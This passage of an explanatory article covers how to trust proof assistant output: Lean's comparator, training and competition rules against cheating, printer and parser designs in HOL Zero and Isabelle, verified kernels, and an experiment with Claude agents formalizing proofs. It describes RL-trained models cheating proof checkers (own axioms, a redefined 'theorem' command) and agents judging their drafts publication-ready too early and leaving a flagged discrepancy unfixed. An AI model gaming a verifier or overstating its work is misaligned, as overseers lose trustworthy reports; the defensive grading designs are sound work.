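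Max argues that reinforcement learning reliably produces models that cheat, and that companies have strong financial reasons to use it with Lean. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean tactics and similar programs, also expects models to cheat and more soundness bugs to appear, but thinks experts would notice quickly because a successful exploit has to pass every test they can think of. For example, the malformed data type in Kumar's "disproof" causes an error when written as ordinary source code. Experts can also examine the terms that comparator exports without running any of the submitter's code. Thomas worries more about an exploit hidden in an enormous proof, and admits having given little thought to errors in the judge's own statement.

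The Lean Language Reference partly addresses this concern by recommending comparator for "proof marketplaces, high-reward proof competitions, unaligned AI". Max and Thomas do not dispute that comparator catches changed notation. Their bet is about the remaining problems, including kernel bugs, faults in the surrounding software and badly specified statements.

Friedman's objection applies even to a perfect checker. In Proofs and Prompts, he says he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He values the process in which mathematicians question a claim until they have convinced themselves, and a certificate does not provide that. A mathematician who wants to build on a proof's ideas needs the understanding that comes from this process, even if a judge deciding only whether to accept the proof does not.

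### Rules for training and competitions

A model that returns a whole file can put notation or a new definition above the theorem. A trainer can prevent this by writing the statement and letting the model supply only the proof. In Jiang's thread, Leni Aniva described a stricter arrangement that uses the tool Pantograph. The model submits one tactic at a time for a goal the trainer has set, and Pantograph rejects any tactic that introduces `sorry`. Aniva warned that a model allowed to submit whole files could add its own axioms.

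DeepSeek's checker treated the absence of an error message as evidence of a proof. Morrison argued that every AI project and every grader of student work should confirm that the claimed theorem is stored in Lean's environment. Morrison added that a file could redefine the `theorem` command to do nothing, and Lean would then accept any "proof" without an error.

The trainer should grade a proof by comparing the stored theorem's internal term with the term of the trainer's own statement, in a separate process that the model's tactics cannot reach.

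Comparator meets these requirements but is slow for training, which may involve millions of attempts. A trainer can run a quick check first, send only the proofs that pass to comparator, and reward only those that comparator also accepts. Most attempts at a hard problem fail the quick check, so the extra computation may be modest. In Rute's discussion, GasStationManager recommended the safest possible checking during training, despite the extra computation, because repairing a model afterwards would waste the computation already used to train it.

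Competitions can apply the same rules. Lean's formalization leaderboard has people review each problem in advance and uses comparator to verify the solutions. Organizers should also announce the permitted axioms beforehand to avoid the kind of manual review that Harmonic's proofs required. They should limit time and memory too, since few of them could check an entry the size of the Fermat proof.

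## Building parsers and printers that show what was proved

Comparator lets a judge ignore what a submission displays, but someone still has to read the challenge file, and people read a proof assistant's ordinary output as they work on their own proofs. Several developers have tried to make that output trustworthy by changing how proof assistants parse and print.

### Reading the text back before showing it

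Wiedijk suggested a small repair for existing printers. After printing a term, the system parses the text and compares the result with the original. If they differ, it prints a more explicit form. In outline, with three levels of detail as an example:

```
show(t):
    for style in [ordinary, with types, fully explicit]:
        text = print(t, style)
        if parse(text) succeeds and returns t:
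            return text
    report an error: no text for t reads back
```

Lean normally prints `0 ≤ ↑n` for the theorem that a natural number converted to an integer is never negative. Parsing that text gives a statement about natural numbers, so the system would print `0 ≤ (↑n : Int)` instead, which parses back to the original theorem. Most statements would pass this check on the first attempt and look the same as before, and libraries could keep their notation.

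The repair slows every display, because the proof assistant must run the parser and elaborator at least once more. Since it shows the current goal after each step of a proof, the delay would recur at each step. Developers could limit the test to finished theorems.

Switching an entire statement to the explicit form can also make the output harder to read. If a single number in a long statement lacks a type, that type becomes hard to find among all the other added details. A better version would make only the ambiguous part explicit, but it would have to find that part, perhaps by testing many variations.

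Some terms may have no text that the parser would read back as the same term. In *Strong Mizar wish*, a 2002 mailing-list discussion about the proof assistant Mizar, Wiedijk guessed that this could happen when a newer definition shares the notation of an older one. He pointed out that this didn't matter for Mizar's checker, which printed only error numbers. The person who replied agreed that the problem could arise in a new environment, and gave the job of removing such clashes to Mizar's Library Committee. HOL Light's parser likewise has no syntax for a variable named `n<0 ∧ 0`, so the procedure above would end with an error.

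An error is still better than a misleading theorem. But the repair does not detect mistakes that the parser and printer share, as when both swap "true" and "false" or a Lean file gives `+` a new meaning. The test also covers only the definitions and notation in force when the system ran it.

### HOL Zero's syntax

Mark Adams designed HOL Zero so that every term can be written unambiguously. This required changes to the parser as well as the printer, because the system must be able to read whatever it prints.

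HOL Zero puts **irregular names** in quotation marks. A name is irregular if the parser would not otherwise read it as a single name, for example because it contains a space or mixes letters with symbols. With quotation marks, the theorem that Hales reported looks like this, with `?` for "there exists" and `/\` for "and":

```
|- ?n. "n<0 /\ 0" < n
```

The reader can now see that the formula contains one comparison and a variable with an odd name. The operator `-dd-->`, which HOL Light's parser rejected, becomes readable in the same way.

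The syntax also separates variables from constants. In HOL Light, `?X. X < X` can mean that some number is greater than the constant `X`. A printer can prevent this confusion by marking any variable that shares a constant's name, for instance with a percent sign, as in `?%X. X < %X`.

Variables that share a name but have different types are harder to handle. HOL systems usually infer missing types by the Hindley-Milner method. The parser gives each unknown type a placeholder, works out which types must be equal for the formula to fit together, and solves the resulting equations. HOL Light's kernel lets one variable name have two types in the same term, but its parser does not, so the parser would reject the output of a printer that simply added the types. Adams therefore adapted the Hindley-Milner method to accept several variables with the same name.

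HOL Zero then adds **only the type annotations that the text needs**. To see how these measures work together, take the theorem that looked like a contradiction in HOL Light, and suppose that the file also defines a constant called `x`:

```
(!y. y = x) /\ ~(!y. y = x)
```

Here `!` means "for all" and `~` means "not". The first `x` is a variable of a one-element type, written `unit` below, and the second is a natural number variable.

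1. The names `x` and `y` are regular, so neither needs quotation marks.
2. Both occurrences of `x` are variables, but a constant has the same name, so the printer marks them: `(!y. y = %x) /\ ~(!y. y = %x)`.
3. Without types, nothing in the text distinguishes the two variables or says what kind of object they are. The printer adds a type to each.
4. The two sides of an equation must have the same type, so each `y` gets its type from the `%x` beside it and needs no annotation.

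The result is:

```
(!y. y = (%x:unit)) /\ ~(!y. y = (%x:nat))
```

A reader can see that the first half is about a type with one element and the second half is about numbers, so the two no longer seem to contradict each other. The parser can also recover the original term. The choice of marks is a matter of taste, but the printer and parser must agree on them.

HOL Zero's reliability depends on careful design and a small program that people can inspect. It has no machine-checked proof that every term it prints reads back correctly.

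### How many types to print

Printing every type would also remove the ambiguity, but the output would be very long. Isabelle's users ran into this problem when they began copying displayed formulas into their proofs. In a mailing-list thread, Capel (2009) reported a formula that became more general when Isabelle read it back, which caused trouble in a proof. Brian Huffman replied that even the option for showing types was not enough, and gave this example:

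```
(of_int (?w::int) < of_int (?z::int)) = (?w < ?z)
```

The function `of_int` converts an integer to another type of number, such as a real. The display gives the types of the variables but not the type that `of_int` converts to. Huffman and Tobias Nipkow, one of Isabelle's developers, agreed that the option was meant for human readers and never guaranteed that Isabelle could parse its output. Huffman proposed a new option that would show exactly enough types.

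Michael Norrish, who had been working on HOL4's printer, proposed a simple rule in which the printer annotates every variable with its type. It also annotates a constant together with its arguments if the arguments leave part of the type open. For example, `K` takes two arguments and returns the first, so the type of `K x` depends on the type of the missing second argument, and the printer annotates `K x`. The empty list has no arguments to determine its type, so the printer always annotates it. If a printed form could stand for several constants, the rule treats it as if its type were open.

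In Huffman's example, the rule annotates the variables and both uses of `of_int`. This makes the type visible, but one annotation would be enough, because both sides of the less-than sign must have the same type and `of_int` accepts only integers.

Steffen Smolka and Jasmin Blanchette later wrote an algorithm that looks for type annotations that can be omitted. They needed it for Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that finds proofs automatically and writes them out as text. Several other Isabelle tools now use the same code. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports a mistake in it. In Isabelle2025-2, an attempt to speed up or simplify the output sometimes dropped an annotation that the text needed. This is why the pair of constants `c` and `d`, which share the type α, appeared as `(c, d)`.

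Two other faults affected annotations that the algorithm had correctly kept. An empty list of natural numbers appeared as `[]`, without its type, and an annotation on a bound variable produced the garbled text `_type_constraint_`. The researchers repaired the code and added automatic tests. They also wanted a precise statement of what the algorithm should do, because Smolka and Blanchette had described its goals only informally.

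### Correct and minimal annotations

In Isabelle's internal terms, every constant and variable has a type. A printed version may leave some of the types out. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* calls this version a **correct printing** if type inference can recover exactly the original types from it. An algorithm should meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** its output is always a correct printing.
- **Minimality:** removing any of the remaining annotations would make the printing incorrect.

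Type inference returns the most general types that fit the text. The paper proves that if a text has two different solutions, it also has two different most general ones. So if the original types are the only most general solution, no other, more specific solution fits the text.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Remove all types from the term and infer the most general types. Some of these contain type variables, which mark what the bare text leaves open.
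2. Start again with a version of the term that shows the original type at every position.
3. Choose an annotated position and look at the type variables that step 1 found there. If each of them also occurs at some other position that still has an annotation, remove the annotation.
4. Repeat step 3 until no more annotations can go.

For the pair `(c, d)`, step 1 gives `c` the type *a* and `d` the type *b*, so the pair has the type *a* × *b*. In the original term, both *a* and *b* stand for α. Once the algorithm has removed the annotations on the function that forms pairs, three are left:

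| Position | Original type | Type inferred from the bare text |
|---|---|---|
| `c` | α | *a* |
| `d` | α | *b* |
| the whole pair | α × α | *a* × *b* |

The algorithm can remove the annotation on the whole pair, because `c` still covers *a* and `d` still covers *b*. It must then keep the other two, and the output is `(c::α, d::α)`. It can instead remove the annotations on `c` and `d` and keep the one on the pair, which gives `(c, d)::α × α`. Both results are minimal because neither has an annotation that can be removed, but the second uses only one. Smolka and Blanchette indicated that finding the smallest set of annotations is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large term. Their program returns a result that it cannot shorten by removing annotations, though a smaller set may exist.

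The proof of completeness relies on the fact that replacing each type variable in the inferred types with the right type produces the original term. An annotation shows the replacements for all the type variables at its position. If the annotations together cover every type variable, they determine every replacement, so only one typing fits.

Minimality follows from the same idea in reverse. Removing any annotation the algorithm kept leaves at least one type variable with no annotation to determine it. Replacing that variable with a different type produces another valid typing that agrees with all the remaining annotations, so type inference can no longer recover the original.

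The theorem covers a simplified version of the program that leaves out the optimizations, including the kind that caused the mistake. It assumes the standard result that most general types exist. Its terms have no type classes or custom notation, and each bound variable has a different name. The theorem also covers only annotated terms and not the printed text, so a printer could choose the right annotations and then lose them while writing the text, as Isabelle2025-2 did with the empty list.

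### What the AI agents proved

The researchers used the problem to test how well AI could help with this kind of work. One of them wrote a proof by hand, while an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 independently wrote another from the informal description, the corrected program and an example run. A second agent formalized both proofs in Isabelle. In another experiment, a researcher suggested treating the removal of annotations as a case of a standard optimization problem, and an agent reworked the proof accordingly. The researchers wrote none of the Isabelle code.

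| Author of the informal proof | Work on the informal proof | Isabelle code | AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a researcher | about five days | 1,938 lines | $139 to formalize |
| Claude | two hours of computing and a day of human review | 2,071 lines | $70 for the proof, $140 to formalize |
| Claude, with a researcher's hint | under three hours to connect the two problems | about 2,000 lines, 200 of them from an earlier project | $93 in total |

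The agent's draft also improved the human one. The researcher had confused minimality with the simpler fact that the algorithm stops when every remaining annotation fails its test, and so had not seen a need to prove minimality. The agent's draft showed that the connection between that test and recovering types needed a proof.

Isabelle checked the proofs, so the reviewers could concentrate on the statements, where they found several mistakes. The first informal version of the minimality claim was trivially true and had no bearing on the algorithm. A formal version proved completeness and minimality in an abstract setting but never applied the results to the algorithm's output. In the formalization of the human proof, the agent assumed properties of the test in step 3 before defining the test. Someone could have derived a contradiction from those assumptions, although the agent's proof did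 not.

The agents corrected these mistakes after the reviews, but one smaller discrepancy remained despite repeated comments. The formalization of Claude's proof is described as allowing annotations to be removed in any order, but it fixes one order, unlike the formalization of the human proof. The agents had reviewed their own drafts and found some errors, but they judged the work ready for publication well before the human reviewer did. Reviewers therefore need to read the statement of a proof about a printer as carefully as that of any other submission.

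### Proofs about whole provers

Other researchers have verified the program that produces the theorems. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *HOL with Definitions*, verified a version of HOL Light's kernel written in CakeML, a programming language designed for verified software. Their proof has four layers:

1. In Wiedijk's stateless HOL, where each constant carries its own definition, every rule of inference preserves truth in a model built from sets.
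2. Whatever ordinary HOL proves with its changing list of definitions, stateless HOL can prove too, after a translation.
3. A set of functions modelled closely on HOL Light's OCaml code follows the rules of ordinary HOL.
4. A tool translates these functions into CakeML and proves that the translation behaves the same way.

Together, the layers show that a kernel function given valid theorems returns only valid theorems. The result assumes that a suitable universe of sets exists. If HOL is consistent, it cannot prove this assumption itself, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

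The proof covers the kernel but not the display. As a next step, Kumar and colleagues planned a complete interactive session "verified to never print a false theorem". The CakeML project has since built Candle, a verified clone of HOL Light that accepts the same variant of OCaml syntax. Candle's correctness theorem covers the program down to the machine code that runs on the processor and guarantees that every theorem the program exports is valid in higher-order logic.

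That is a stronger guarantee than other proof assistants offer, but it does not make every line on the screen trustworthy. An ordinary print command can write `|- F`, which looks like a proof of "false", without involving the kernel. The guarantee is also limited to the theorem behind the exported text. The formula with `n<0 ∧ 0` as a variable name is a valid theorem, so ruling out its misleading display requires a separate proof about the text.

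Isabelle's kernel is complicated, partly because it runs several tasks at once for speed, so Nipkow and Roßkopf (2021), in *Isabelle's Metalogic*, verified a separate checker instead. Isabelle records a proof as a data structure called a proof term, and the checker checks whether this term proves the stated proposition. They proved that any proposition the checker accepts follows from the given axioms and hypotheses under the rules of Isabelle's basic logic.

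The checker receives the proposition from Isabelle's memory through 150 lines of unverified code, which convert it from Isabelle's data format to the checker's. The conversion is nearly one-to-one because Nipkow and Roßkopf modelled their data types on Isabelle's. But users cannot inspect the proposition in memory directly, so they have to trust the part of Isabelle that produced it from the source file.

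Nipkow and Roßkopf propose a "(possibly verified) presentation layer" that would write out Isabelle's internal data in readable form without the problems Adams identified. It could display proofs as well as statements, so a checker could read them as text without connecting to Isabelle's memory.

They leave open what should be proved about such a layer. One useful theorem would be that a small, fixed parser always recovers the term from the printed text. The parser would then always distinguish different terms. A reader would still have to learn the fixed grammar and check that its words and symbols have their ordinary meanings.

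| Work | What the proof covers | What it guarantees about the display |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | the kernel's functions | nothing |
| Candle | the running program, down to machine code | exported theorems are valid |
| Nipkow and Roßkopf | a separate proof checker | nothing yet; they propose a presentation layer |
| *Just Type It in Isabelle!* | a simplified algorithm for choosing annotations | readers and parsers can recover the types |

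### What each design gives up

**Extensible notation** is the hardest feature to combine with a guarantee. In the 2009 thread, Norrish warned that "all bets are off" once users change the parser or printer with their own code, as both Isabelle and HOL4 allow. A system can still let users declare an operator and its precedence, because it can check the declaration for clashes, but it cannot predict what an arbitrary program will print. Testing each output by reading it back allows more kinds of extension, since the test does not depend on how the text was produced, but hostile code in the same process can interfere with it.

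Readability suffers less than one might expect, because quotation marks and variable markers appear only where names are irregular or clash, which is rare in honest work, and Smolka and Blanchette's algorithm keeps type annotations to a minimum. Readers may still prefer a few more annotations. In `(c, d)::α × α`, they have to match the parts of the type with the parts of the pair, whereas `(c::α, d::α)` shows each type next to its component.

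The effect on speed depends on what the system has to do again. Reading back one theorem takes little time compared with checking a large proof. Verified and deliberately simple programs can be much slower, as HOL Zero was at importing the Kepler proof. With the verified checker running, Isabelle needed 26 minutes for 10,000 lines of its HOL library, and the checker took up about 90% of the running time in these tests. Nipkow and Roßkopf had checked only about 12% of the main library by then. They blamed inefficient data structures, which they planned to replace, so verification does not have to be this slow.

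Compatibility is the main obstacle to adopting a new prover with a better display. Users of HOL Light or Isabelle have built large libraries and don't want to start again. *The Common HOL Platform* (Adams, 2015) addresses this by defining a standard theory and programming interface for the HOL family. Adams adapted HOL Light and an older system, hol90, to the standard, and built HOL Zero to follow it from the start. A team can therefore keep working in HOL Light and move the finished proof to HOL Zero for display. Lean and Rocq use different logics, so their users would need a platform of their own.

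People developing proofs need fast output with familiar notation, while a few extra seconds or annotations matter little to a judge. A proof assistant could therefore keep its extensible printer for daily work and add a strict one for judging, much as Pollack proposed an official syntax alongside a convenient one. For Lean, the strict printer could take the terms that comparator exports, so that the submission's notation and printing code never reach it. It could then use a small fixed set of mathematical symbols, quote irregular names, and parse its own output before showing it to the judge.
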